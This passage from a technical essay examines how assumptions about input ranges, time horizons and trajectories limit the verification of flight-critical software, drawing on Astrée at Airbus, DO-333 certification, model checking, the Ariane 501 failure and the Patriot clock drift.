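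exp((πp + 3)/40) = exp((18.8 + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7.

A more realistic version of this shape gave a phase margin of 35 degrees, while the standard military specification required 45. The calculation does not assume any particular control law. Stein recalls that several teams had argued over their designs before accepting that none could meet the requirement. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification. Engineers then measured its stability margins in flight, and the aircraft completed 374 test flights without an accident.

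NASA researcher Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked Stein's analysis against detailed models of the X-29. He confirmed that 40 radians per second was an appropriate figure for the available bandwidth but found that Stein had given the wrong reason for it. Stein attributed the limit to fuselage bending and the computer's sampling rate, but according to NASA's documents, the first bending motions began at about 70 radians per second and the sampling was fast enough. The limit came mainly from the actuators, together with the part of the control law that compensates for their lag. Without that compensation, the bandwidth would have been about 25 radians per second. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, and the limit is less absolute than Stein suggested. Grauer concludes that the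 method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design, for which he still prefers conventional margin calculations and simulation.

He also applied it to the X-59, a NASA aircraft built to produce a quieter sonic boom. Its worst instability is about half as fast as the X-29's, but its structure starts to vibrate at about 33 radians per second, which leaves the controller little usable bandwidth. In parts of the envelope the usual margins were again hard to achieve. The military requirements are meant to cover an aircraft's whole life cycle, so NASA's engineers worked out lower ones for the X-59's particular mission.

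## Airbus flight control code: a proof that assumes ten hours of flight

A cleared control law must still be written as a program, and the program can fail even if the law is right. The linear equations in a clearance assume the controller's arithmetic is exact, but a flight computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, typically 32 or 64, so it rounds most results. A result can also be too large to store, which is called an overflow. Overflow is a run-time error, as are dividing by zero and reading past the end of a table. After some of these errors, the C language standard no longer defines what the program will do next.

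Airbus adopted an analyser called Astrée to prove that its flight control programs contain no such errors. Researchers at the École normale supérieure in Paris started work on it in 2001, and the German company AbsInt has sold it since 2009. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, a survey by its developers (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues), describes the method and its first use, on the main flight control software of airliners. The proof covers ten hours of flight and assumes ranges for the program's inputs instead of modelling the aircraft.

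### How Astrée proves the absence of errors

A test runs a program on one combination of inputs at a time. Astrée uses a theory called abstract interpretation to work on sets of values instead. For each point in the program, it computes a set that contains every value a variable could have there, and usually some values it could not have.

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) gives a small example. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and the program computes y = x − 0.2x. An analyser that handles each operation separately subtracts the range 0 to 0.2 from the range 0 to 1 and gets −0.2 to 1. The true range is 0 to 0.8, because both terms contain the same x. If the program then divided by y + 0.1, this analyser would calculate a range of −0.1 to 1.1 for the divisor and warn of division by zero, although the divisor is never below 0.1. Astrée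 avoids this by simplifying the expression to 0.8x first.

The method produces such false alarms, but it never misses a real error, because the computed range always contains the true one. An analysis without alarms therefore proves that no run-time error can occur, as long as its assumptions hold. No analyser can finish, catch every error and raise no false alarms on every possible program, because the underlying question is undecidable (no algorithm can answer it in every case). Astrée's developers accepted false alarms and tried to make them rare for one family of programs.

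Those programs consist of one large loop whose body runs once per tick. Astrée looks for an invariant of the loop by working out what one pass could do to the initial values, then widening the ranges until another pass produces nothing outside them. It widens to the next number in a list of thresholds so that it doesn't keep widening by tiny amounts forever. In the first section's wind example, with a wind of at most 0.0001 per tick, any bound of 1.0 or more is invariant, so Astrée could stop at the first threshold above 1.0.

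Ranges are not enough to analyze some common code. For example, a digital filter may smooth a sensor signal by combining each new reading with the filter's last two outputs, and the developers' earlier methods could only conclude that such an output might take any value. Blanchet and colleagues therefore added ellipses. For two successive outputs X and Y, Astrée looks for a number k such that X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k after every pass, where a and b are the filter's coefficients.

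The developers refined Astrée on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could treat every alarm as false in principle and look for its cause. They aimed for almost no false alarms because they estimated that even at a rate of 5 per cent, dismissing them by hand in a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years.

None of this checks the control law. For the controller in the worked example, with an error between −1 and 1, Astrée can prove that the correction lies between −0.0201 and 0.0201 and never overflows. The proof would still succeed if a programmer had typed the correction with the wrong sign. Souyris and Delmas, two Airbus engineers, call it obvious in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that a proof of no run-time errors does not prove a program safe. Airbus used other tools to bound execution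 time and memory use and to study the precision of the calculations.

### Why the proof needs a time limit

Bertrane and colleagues outline the Airbus programs. Each program sets up its variables, then enters a "loop for 10h". On each pass it reads the sensors, computes new outputs, sends them to the actuators and waits for the next tick. Ticks are 10 milliseconds apart, so ten hours contain 3,600,000 of them.

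A second Airbus paper, *Astrée* by Delmas and Souyris, shows where engineers recorded this number. In the paper's outline of the program, the loop runs forever, and the limit of 3,600,000 is set in a configuration file for the analysis. The proof assumes a ten-hour horizon, but nothing in the outline stops or restarts the program after ten hours.

Astrée needs the limit partly because of counters. Flight control programs count external events, and a counter that keeps increasing will eventually overflow. Blanchet and colleagues found that these counters caused many false alarms. Each counter increases at most once per tick, so they added a hidden clock to Astrée and had it relate each counter to the clock. Limiting the clock to 3,600,000 ticks therefore limits each counter to 3,600,000, well below the maximum of about 2.1 billion for a 32-bit integer.

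The other reason is rounding. Automatically generated code sometimes divides a variable x by a constant at the start of the loop and multiplies it by the same constant at the end. In exact arithmetic x would not change. On a computer, each pass can increase its size by a small relative error a and a small absolute error b:

|x(t+1)| ≤ (1 + a) |x(t)| + b.

If x starts no larger than m, repeating this t times gives

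|x(t)| ≤ (1 + a)ᵗ m + b ((1 + a)ᵗ − 1)/a.

Bertrane and colleagues print the formula with a different constant term, apparently a slip, but the same growth factor (1 + a)ᵗ. Because b is extremely small, the result depends almost entirely on this factor. It exceeds 1 for any positive a, so no fixed bound is invariant, as with the loop with factor 1.0001 in the worked example. Without a time horizon, Astrée could not rule out x growing until it overflowed.

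With 32-bit numbers, *a* may be near 10⁻⁷, and Bertrane and colleagues calculate a factor of about 1.43 after ten hours. With 64-bit numbers, *a* may be near 10⁻¹³, and the factor is almost exactly 1. The table extends the calculation to longer periods.

| Continuous running time | Growth factor, a = 10⁻⁷ | Growth factor, a = 10⁻¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.43 | 1.0000004 |
| 20 hours | 2.05 | 1.0000007 |
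| 100 hours | 37 | 1.000004 |
| 1,000 hours | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.00004 |

These are worst cases, in which every rounding error shifts the value in the same direction. Even then, a 32-bit variable that started at 1 would take about 100 days to reach the largest number it can hold, so assuming ten hours of flight leaves a wide margin for this kind of drift.

Souyris and Delmas describe the limit as the maximum duration of an aircraft's mission. Many long-haul flights last more than ten hours, and a proof for 3,600,000 ticks does not strictly cover the rest of such a flight. Rerunning the analysis with a limit of 20 hours would probably succeed, since the drift factor only rises to about 2. The starting point of the count matters more. The clock in the proof starts with the program, which may be well before take-off, and if the computer stays on between flights, the second flight counts toward the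 same ten hours. The assumption then holds only if somebody restarts the computer often enough, as operators of the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 later had to do for other systems.

### Input ranges in place of an aircraft

Bertrane and colleagues state that their analysis is open loop. At each tick, every sensor may deliver any value in its declared range, so an airspeed reading could go from its minimum to its maximum in 10 milliseconds.

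Because the proof leaves out the plant, it covers every aircraft whose sensors stay within the declared ranges, including aircraft that could not exist, and an error in an aerodynamic model cannot invalidate it. If the declared range includes every value the hardware register can hold, even a broken sensor cannot violate it. Bertrane and colleagues argue that well-designed software should be ready for any value from the register. A narrower range produces fewer false alarms, but it is a claim about the aircraft that someone has to justify. A claim of that kind was false on the first Ariane 5 rocket.

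The time limit also partly compensates for the lack of a plant model. Suppose a controller keeps a running total and adds 0.01 times the error at each tick, with the error between −1 and 1. In flight, the aircraft responds to the controller and the error changes sign, so the total stays small. In an open-loop analysis, the error may stay at 1 throughout. The total then reaches 36,000 after ten hours, which is harmless, but without a time limit it would grow indefinitely unless the program itself capped it.

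Airbus had to supply further assumptions about code that Astrée could not analyse. Delmas and Souyris replaced the sine and cosine functions with stand-ins that return some number between −1 and 1, and they rewrote a few assembly-language functions in C or removed them. Users also tell Astrée how the target computer stores numbers.

Bertrane and colleagues warn that users must review such hypotheses with the utmost care, because Astrée takes them for granted and its results are sound only for executions in which they hold. If an engineer typed 3,600 instead of 3,600,000, the proof would cover only 36 seconds of flight, and Astrée would raise no extra alarms.

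### From 467 alarms to none

In 2007 Delmas and Souyris reported using Astrée on an Airbus control program of about 200,000 lines, with more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours on a 2.6 GHz PC. The first run produced 467 alarms.

The engineers had to investigate every alarm, because a real error can hide others. If a program divides by X on two successive lines and X might be zero, Astrée raises an alarm only on the first. It assumes that execution stops there if X is zero, so it excludes zero when analysing the second line. The engineers traced each alarm backwards through the program to the point where a variable's range suddenly grew. Then they copied the surrounding code into a small test program so they could try remedies quickly.

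One source of alarms was a routine called SYNC. Its input lay between about −5,000 and 6,700, but Astrée computed an output range about 200 times wider. After a second use of SYNC, the range covered all 32-bit numbers, which caused alarms in the code that followed. The engineers could not fix this with the existing settings. Astrée's developers found that the tool was widening ranges too often and added an option to widen them less often, which left 327 alarms.

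Many of these came from a function that interpolates between table entries and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the case Delmas and Souyris examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, so the divisor could not be zero. Astrée had merged all possible positions in the table, so its analysis no longer distinguished neighbouring entries from other pairs. The engineers inserted an instruction to analyse each position separately, and the total fell to 11.

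At least two of the 11 were genuine. In one, the program checked that two hardware inputs were large enough and then divided by their sum. The inputs were volatile, meaning the hardware could change them at any moment, so they could pass the check and then be zero when the program read them again for the division. In the other, which Souyris and Delmas describe, the program stored the constant 3,090,427,953 in a signed 32-bit variable, whose limit is 2,147,483,647. Most compilers would handle this as the programmer intended, but the C standard does not guarantee it. A small change to how the constant was written fixed the problem.

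The Airbus engineers eventually reached zero alarms without being experts in the underlying theory, but they needed help from Astrée's developers and expected that later changes to a program might require it again. By the time of the developers' survey, Astrée had analysed Airbus programs of 100,000 to a million lines in 2 to 53 hours without false alarms. In under an hour, it also cleared 14,000 lines of safety software for the Automated Transfer Vehicle, a European cargo spacecraft, in a C version generated from a design model. The spacecraft flew with an Ada version, so the result is good evidence about the algorithms but does not cover the code that flew.

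### Certification credit for proofs

Airbus did not treat Astrée as a substitute for testing, but it did replace some tests with a different kind of proof, which its engineers call unit proof. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, describes the process. An engineer writes a precondition on each C function's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. Once the function is written, a theorem-proving tool tries to show that the postcondition holds whenever the precondition does. Airbus used this in place of unit tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* names the tool as Caveat and says that Airbus applied it to significant portions of the A380's Flight Control and Guidance Unit.

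Unlike Astrée's analysis, unit proof can show that a function computes what its written requirement specifies. Airbus found it cheaper than unit testing overall, mainly because it makes maintenance easier. But under DO-178B, Airbus had to negotiate with the authorities to have unit proof accepted as an alternative method.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, made this a standard option by allowing developers to use proofs for many verification objectives that they would otherwise meet by review, analysis or testing. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, explains the conditions in the supplement's 2010 draft. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The method must be sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it might be false. Developers must also describe and justify every assumption,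 including those about data ranges and the target computer.

Brown and colleagues write that tests of the executable program remain mandatory even when proof is used, partly because engineers usually prove things about source code, while the aircraft runs compiled code. Developers who rely on a source-code proof must show that the compiler preserves the proved property, either by qualifying the compiler, which means building a formal case that it works correctly, or by examining its output. According to Moy and Ledinot, few companies qualify compilers, because it takes too much effort.

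DO-333 also replaces structural coverage with other checks, since a proof does not execute code. Developers must show that they have fully verified each requirement, that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and that no output depends on data it shouldn't. They must also review the code to find any that serves no requirement. These checks can find gaps in the requirements, but Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement.

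An analyser such as Astrée may need qualification if developers rely on its results without checking them. A companion document, DO-330, covers tool qualification. Qualification supports the claim that the tool works as specified, but the user still supplies the ten-hour limit and the input ranges.

The rule about assumptions is the part of DO-333 most relevant to the time limit. It would require a team claiming credit for an analysis like Astrée's to state and justify the ten-hour limit. The software team may not be able to justify it, because how long a computer stays on depends on airline operations and maintenance. The justification would have to come from the system-level process described in the first section, and somebody would have to tell the aircraft's operators about the limit.

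Dassault, the French maker of Falcon business jets, tried using proofs to verify robustness, meaning correct behaviour under abnormal inputs. Its engineers set ranges for the flight control software's inputs and tried to prove a few hundred assertions, mostly that values passed to library functions stayed within limits. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 per cent of them, and theorem provers handled the rest. Dassault had previously justified these assertions by hand because designing tests for them was costly and inconclusive.

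NASA expected companies and authorities to need more guidance than DO-333 gives, and in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to provide some. The resulting report, *Formal methods case studies for DO-333* (Cofer and Miller, 2014), applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a dual-channel flight guidance system, which computes the pitch and roll commands that keep an aircraft on its chosen path. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* describes the purpose as showing what evidence each method can produce for DO-178C's verification objectives. The studies are not a complete certification effort.

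### Model checking the design

Astrée analyses finished C code, but engineers can find mistakes earlier by analysing the design. Many draw controllers as block diagrams in Simulink, and *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes software that translates these diagrams for a model checker. A model checker explores every state the design can reach and, if a required property fails, produces a sequence of events that leads to the failure.

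CerTA FCS, a research programme led by Lockheed Martin, compared this with testing on the control system of an unmanned aircraft. The comparison covered the redundancy manager, which combines the readings of three identical sensors and rejects faulty ones. *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems* (Storm, 2009) reports the model checker's results.

| Part of the redundancy manager | Reachable states | Properties checked | Errors confirmed |
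|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor voter | 6.0 × 10¹³ | 48 | 5 |
| Failure processing | 2.1 × 10⁴ | 6 | 3 |
| Reset manager | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 8 | 4 |

Testing took 60 per cent of the total effort and found no errors, while model checking took 40 per cent and found 12. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of model checking. Storm says that the tests were not comprehensive, and that a full programme would probably have found three of the errors. None of the 12 was in the two severity classes that affect flight safety, one was redundant, and three concerned a requirement that the demonstration system did not implement. But several involved intermittent or nearly simultaneous sensor failures, which are very hard for testers to create on a complete system.

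This analysis represents the aircraft only as three sensor readings and their status flags. A model checker lets these inputs vary freely at each step unless an engineer constrains them, so it checks failures in every order. Like Astrée's input ranges, this covers any aircraft but cannot show how one would fly. The analysis needs no time limit, because a design with finitely many states can be explored completely. To keep the number of states manageable, the engineers moved failure processing into a separate model and replaced some operations with simpler blocks, so the model they checked differed slightly from the original design.

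A NASA-led team had a detailed aircraft model but left it out of the proofs. In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) studied the Transport Class Model, a simulation of a twin-engine airliner weighing about 250,000 pounds. It includes nonlinear aerodynamics, engines, actuators and noisy sensors. The team analysed only the guidance and control part. Because the simulation had no written requirements, they derived 20 properties from federal regulations and Boeing 737 training manuals.

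Their model checker used k-induction, a generalisation of the invariant method. It shows that a property holds for the first k steps, and that if it holds for any k steps in a row, it also holds at the next. A successful proof therefore covers every time step. The team proved 17 of the 20 properties, but had to split six of those into claims about separate components. The other three concerned functions that the model did not contain.

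The early runs exposed errors in the model. For example, a pilot's inputs did not override the autopilot on all three axes, and some components produced commands while switched off. The team also had to state a previously unwritten assumption that the controllers for altitude and for flight path angle are never active together.

All but eight of the requirements also needed assumptions about the physics of the aircraft. Aerospace experts confirmed these assumptions, but nobody proved them. For example, one requirement was that the guidance system can make the aircraft climb at a chosen rate. Brat and colleagues reduced this to a requirement that the controller command the nose further up whenever the aircraft is climbing too slowly. They assumed that the inner control loops and the aircraft would turn that command into a faster climb. Working out the physical assumptions took about half a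 person-month, and running the proofs took less than half as long.

A command in the right direction does not guarantee safety. In the worked example, the correction always pushed the error towards zero, but the error still grew on the real plant. Brat and colleagues left stability to established control theory, which relies on a plant model and so reintroduces the model gap.

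## Ariane 501: software reused outside its assumed trajectory

A proof like Airbus's assumes input ranges that hold for one vehicle but may not hold when the same software flies on a new one. An assumption of this kind failed on 4 June 1996, on the first flight of Ariane 5, Europe's new satellite launcher. About 37 seconds after its main engine started, the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded near the launch site at Kourou in French Guiana. Its guidance units ran software from Ariane 4, an older launcher that gained horizontal speed much more slowly. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, puts the loss at 1.9 billion French francs (then about 370 million US dollars) and a year's delay.

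The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which reported about five weeks after starting work. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports that searchers recovered both guidance units from the swamp and savanna around the launch pad. The board could read the units' memories and establish which instruction had failed.

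### From an overflow to a swerve

Ariane 5 measured its motion with an inertial reference system, in which a small computer calculates the rocket's attitude and velocity from gyroscope and accelerometer readings. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. The main computer used data from the active unit to steer the engine nozzles and would switch to the backup if that unit failed.

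One quantity in the units' software was the horizontal bias, BH, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The line of code, which Miné (2012) shows in *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides, first divides BH by a scaling constant q. The conversion therefore works only while

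BH ≤ 32,767 q.

Above that limit, the processor raised an exception called an operand error. The table gives the sequence of events, timed from main engine ignition.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The inertial units enter flight mode |
| About 7 s | Lift-off |
| 36.7 s | BH overflows in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| About 0.05 s later | BH overflows in the active unit, which also shuts down |
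| 39 s | The rocket starts to break up |
| 47 s | The function that calculates BH would have stopped |

The specification required a unit that encountered any exception to report a failure, store the details in memory and stop its processor. The active unit therefore sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned until its angle of attack exceeded 20 degrees, the airflow tore the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system destroyed the rocket as designed.

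Le Lann criticises the main computer's design for not separating error messages from flight data, but concedes that separating them would not have saved the flight. Both units had stopped, so the rocket had no attitude information, and a restarted unit cannot recalculate attitude in flight.

Stopping a faulty computer is reasonable when hardware fails at random, because the backup is probably healthy. Lions writes that the Ariane programme habitually planned only for random hardware failures. A design error affects both units at once, and here following the rule shut down two computers whose hardware was working. The computer scientist Gérard Berry said in a talk, *Logiciels* (1996), that a hundred such rockets would all have exploded at the same point.

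### The trajectory and the 50 seconds

The function that calculated BH aligned the unit by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. Alignment assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known place. In flight, the function treats the rocket's movement as sensor error, so its results are meaningless.

Ariane 4 nevertheless kept alignment running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown. Its units entered flight mode at −9 seconds, and at −5 seconds the launcher began steps that took several hours to reset. If the countdown stopped between those two moments, the team could try again without a new alignment, which normally took 45 minutes or more and could have used up a short launch window. The 50 seconds gave ground equipment time to regain full control. According to Lions, the launch team used this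 feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The project kept it so that the two launchers would share software, and alignment therefore ran for about 40 seconds into the flight. Lions presumes that engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

The model assumption was that BH would stay below its limit during those 40 seconds, and on Ariane 4 it did, with an adequate margin. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at first and follows a different path, so its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast.

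A rough calculation shows how the two assumptions combined. Suppose that BH grows in proportion to the time t since lift-off, and that Ariane 5 reaches the limit L after 30 seconds, as it did in June 1996. If BH on Ariane 4 grows at a fifth of that rate, then

Ariane 5: BH = L t/30

Ariane 4: BH = L t/150.

When alignment stops at 40 seconds, Ariane 4 has reached 27 per cent of the limit, while Ariane 5 would have reached 133 per cent. The real growth was less regular, but the comparison shows why the problem did not appear in years of Ariane 4 flights. In the notation of the safety claim, the project kept the horizon T and replaced the plants in P. The change of trajectory would have been harmless if alignment had stopped at lift-off.

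### What the documents recorded

Engineers had known that this conversion could fail. They had examined every operation in the unit's software that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of an operand error. They protected only four, because protection took processor time and the project had set a maximum workload of 80 per cent for the unit's computer. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected, arguing that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

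The Lions report found that the code protected four of the variables but did not explain why the other three were left unprotected. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to that decision. Nobody had deliberately concealed the assumption behind it, but the project had so many documents that an outside reviewer had little chance of finding it.

The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. This was arguably the more serious omission, because even if a comment in the code had said that BH was physically limited, a reviewer would have needed the trajectory to see that the comment was wrong. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the three variables.

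Accounts differ on how good the original reasoning was. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, maintain that the analysis was right for Ariane 4 and became wrong only on Ariane 5. According to Lions, when the engineers decided that BH needed no protection, nobody had fully understood what values it might take after lift-off. If so, the assumption was true of Ariane 4, but nobody had established that it was. Colin O'Halloran, a member of the board, recalled in an interview for Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020) that the supplier had originally included a guard against this overflow and later removed it to reduce the processor's load. Lions mentions only a decision not to add one.

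The FAA asks for a good service record when existing software goes into a new aircraft. Asking for one would not have exposed the problem here either, because the software's excellent record came entirely from Ariane 4 trajectories.

### Why the tests missed it

The supplier tested the inertial unit thoroughly against environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 required. But nobody tested a unit with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. A test bench cannot reproduce a launcher's acceleration, so a realistic test has to feed simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable rotates it. Lions states that such a test would have exposed the failure. The main reason nobody ran this test was that the specification did not include the trajectory.

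At the next level of testing, engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights, varying the atmosphere and the launcher's parameters. They used real hardware for much of the equipment but substituted software models for the two inertial units. The earlier equipment tests had used the real unit but not the Ariane 5 trajectory, so neither level of testing ran the two together. To the main computer, the inertial unit is a sensor and therefore part of the plant, and the software model of this sensor left out the overflow.

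The project had originally planned to include the real units, with simulated signals in place of their gyroscopes and accelerometers. In 1992 it dropped this plan for four reasons:

- Equipment tests should already have fully qualified the units.
- The simulated signals could not match the precision that the navigation software needed.
- Engineers could simulate failures only with a model of the unit.
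- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6, which complicated the electronics between them.

The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project should have sacrificed some precision to test the whole system. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the recorded trajectory, and it failed as it had in flight.

### Would a range proof have caught the error?

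The accident led directly to better tools for finding overflows. *Verification of Control System Software* (Monniaux and Miné, 2019) recounts that a team at INRIA, the French computer science institute, was commissioned to design an overflow analyser that became the commercial tool PolySpace. *Verification of Embedded Software* (Cousot and Cousot) reports that an analysis based on abstract interpretation, the theory behind Astrée, found the origin of the error in Ariane's program.

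That was after the accident, when everyone knew that Ariane 5's trajectory mattered. Before the flight, the result would have depended on the input ranges the engineers chose. The table applies the rough growth rates above to four possible choices, assuming an analyser precise enough to avoid false alarms.

| Motion assumed while alignment runs | Highest BH, relative to the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
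| Rocket standing on the pad | Near zero | Proof succeeds |
| Ariane 4, first 40 seconds of flight | 27% | Proof succeeds |
| Ariane 5, first 40 seconds of flight | 133% | Alarm |
| Any motion at all | No bound | Alarm |

The first row uses the wrong time horizon, because the function also runs in flight. That mistake would have been easy to make, since the function's purpose is to align a stationary rocket. The second row uses the right horizon but the wrong vehicle. In both cases the rocket would be lost even though the mathematics would be sound.

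The last row needs no knowledge of the trajectory, but the engineers would have learned little from the alarm, because they had already identified the conversion as one of the seven at risk. They would have had to decide again whether BH could become that large, a question they had already answered without using the trajectory. A range proof would reliably have caught the error only if someone had supplied Ariane 5's trajectory data, which the partners had agreed to leave out, or if the project had insisted on protecting every conversion that the analyser could not prove safe.

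Berry adds that CNES had ordered a check of this code for overflows, and that the check covered everything except the line that failed. In Lions's slightly different account, the engineers analysed every conversion and then dismissed the risk for three variables. In either case, a record that the check had taken place would have been misleading. The board recommended that reviewers consider the substance of an argument instead of just confirming that verification had taken place.

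### Was it a software error?

The board blamed "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". Le Lann of INRIA objected that the software engineers had made no error. Programmers can choose the range of a variable internal to the program, but BH depends on the rocket's velocity, so the engineers responsible for the whole launcher had to supply its range. Le Lann pointed out that if the supplier had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16-bit limit, the flight would have failed in the same way and the board would presumably have called it a hardware error. Proving every module correct against its specification would not have prevented the failure.

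In a later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann names a single root cause, the failure to specify that alignment should stop at lift-off. The title refers to an imaginary launcher, halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, that would have needed alignment in flight. The next two Ariane 5 launchers, 502 and 503, flew with alignment switched off after lift-off.

The University of Bielefeld's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an overview of the dispute, finds Le Lann's case compelling. His argument about who must supply the range is strong, and it is consistent with Rushby's conclusion that flight software fails because of its requirements. His claim of a single cause is less convincing, because switching off alignment, protecting the conversion or storing BH in a larger integer would each have saved the flight. Lions's findings also include the missing trajectory data and the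 inadequate system tests, so he and Le Lann disagree more about what to call the fault than about what happened.

### Declaring a device's limits

Jézéquel and Meyer called the accident a "reuse specification error". They proposed that every reusable piece of software carry a contract, including a precondition on its inputs. For this conversion, the precondition would be that the horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum. They thought such a contract would probably have prevented the accident, because any competent review team would have checked whether Ariane 5 met the precondition.

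*Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) points out mistakes in that paper's example. The example takes an integer as input, although the failure occurred while the software was producing the integer, and it sets no lower limit. More importantly, Garlington objects that reviewers at the supplier could not have checked even a correct precondition, because they did not have Ariane 5's flight profile. Checking the precondition during flight would not have helped under the existing rules, since a violation would have raised an exception and shut the unit down. Garlington preferred a test of the integrated system, which would have found the fault without any change to the code.

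The board's proposal largely avoids the problem of the missing profile. Lions writes that the unit's specification should have declared the operating restrictions imposed by its design, and that this declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. The supplier can write one without knowing the trajectory. It could have stated, for example, that the unit works only while horizontal velocity stays below a given value during the first 40 seconds of flight. The launcher's designers could then have compared that value with their trajectory without reading any code. The declaration has to use a quantity they recognise, and a limit on BH would have meant little to them. It also has to include the period, because the same speed would be harmless after alignment had stopped.

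Several of the board's fourteen recommendations, reproduced in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, support such declarations. The board recommended that the project make all restrictions on the use of equipment explicit to its reviewers, identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values the equipment provides, and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. It also recommended giving the documents that justify design decisions the same attention as the code, and having people from outside the project help review them.

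The board also recommended doing closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible, running no function in flight unless the rocket needed it, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. The third recommendation would have worked well on Ariane 501, because the value that overflowed had no use after lift-off. It is riskier as a general rule, because a badly wrong measurement can do more harm than a missing one if the main computer cannot detect the error.

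Four days after the date of the report, ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that ESA would act on all the recommendations. Engineers would switch off alignment after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault, and test the unit's electronics with real trajectories. ESA also promised that equipment makers would report how their devices behaved in normal operation and in failure, and that system engineers would tell them how each device would be used in flight. The car standard ISO 26262 later provided for a similar exchange when a supplier develops a component before knowing which vehicle it will go into.

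## Patriot, Boeing 787 and Airbus A350: limits on continuous running time

Ariane 501's software failed within seconds because it had been written for a different rocket. Other software fails only after running continuously for hours or months, when a counter overflows or a clock error grows too large. Restarting the computer before then prevents the failure.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery protecting the air base there did not engage the Scud. The Patriot was a weapon, so the civil certification rules in the earlier sections did not apply to it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, reported in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that the battery had been running for over 100 hours and that its computer was by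 then looking for the Scud in the wrong place.

### The Patriot's clock

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, and computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that the stored value of 0.1 kept 23 digits after the binary point. Multiplied by 2²³ (8,388,608), the exact value would be 838,860.8, but the computer kept only 838,860. Each tick was therefore short by

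0.8 / 8,388,608 ≈ 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ seconds.

In 100 hours, the Patriot's clock counts 3,600,000 tenths of a second. At an error of 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ seconds per tenth, the total error is about 0.34 seconds.

This matters because of how the radar tracked a target. After detecting a possible Scud, the computer used its velocity and the time to predict where it would appear next. It then processed radar returns only from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. A timing error moved the gate by the error multiplied by the target's speed. The GAO calculated the effect:

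| Continuous running time | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 hours | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

The Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli data showed a shift of 20 per cent after 8 hours, so the shift would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours. At Dhahran the gate had shifted by five times that limit.

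The limit also depended on the target's speed. The GAO's distances correspond to a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but the Patriot's designers had planned for Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 670 metres per second. With the same clock drift and gate size, the Patriot could have run for about 60 hours before losing a target at that lower speed. In the notation of the safety claim, the target's motion belongs to the set P, and adding faster targets to P shortened the horizon T.

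### Why the errors did not cancel

The GAO's explanation has a gap. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. If it converts both times in the same way, both are too small by about one part in a million, and so is their difference. Even after 100 hours of running, the error for pulses one second apart would be about a microsecond, in which a Scud travels about 2 millimetres.

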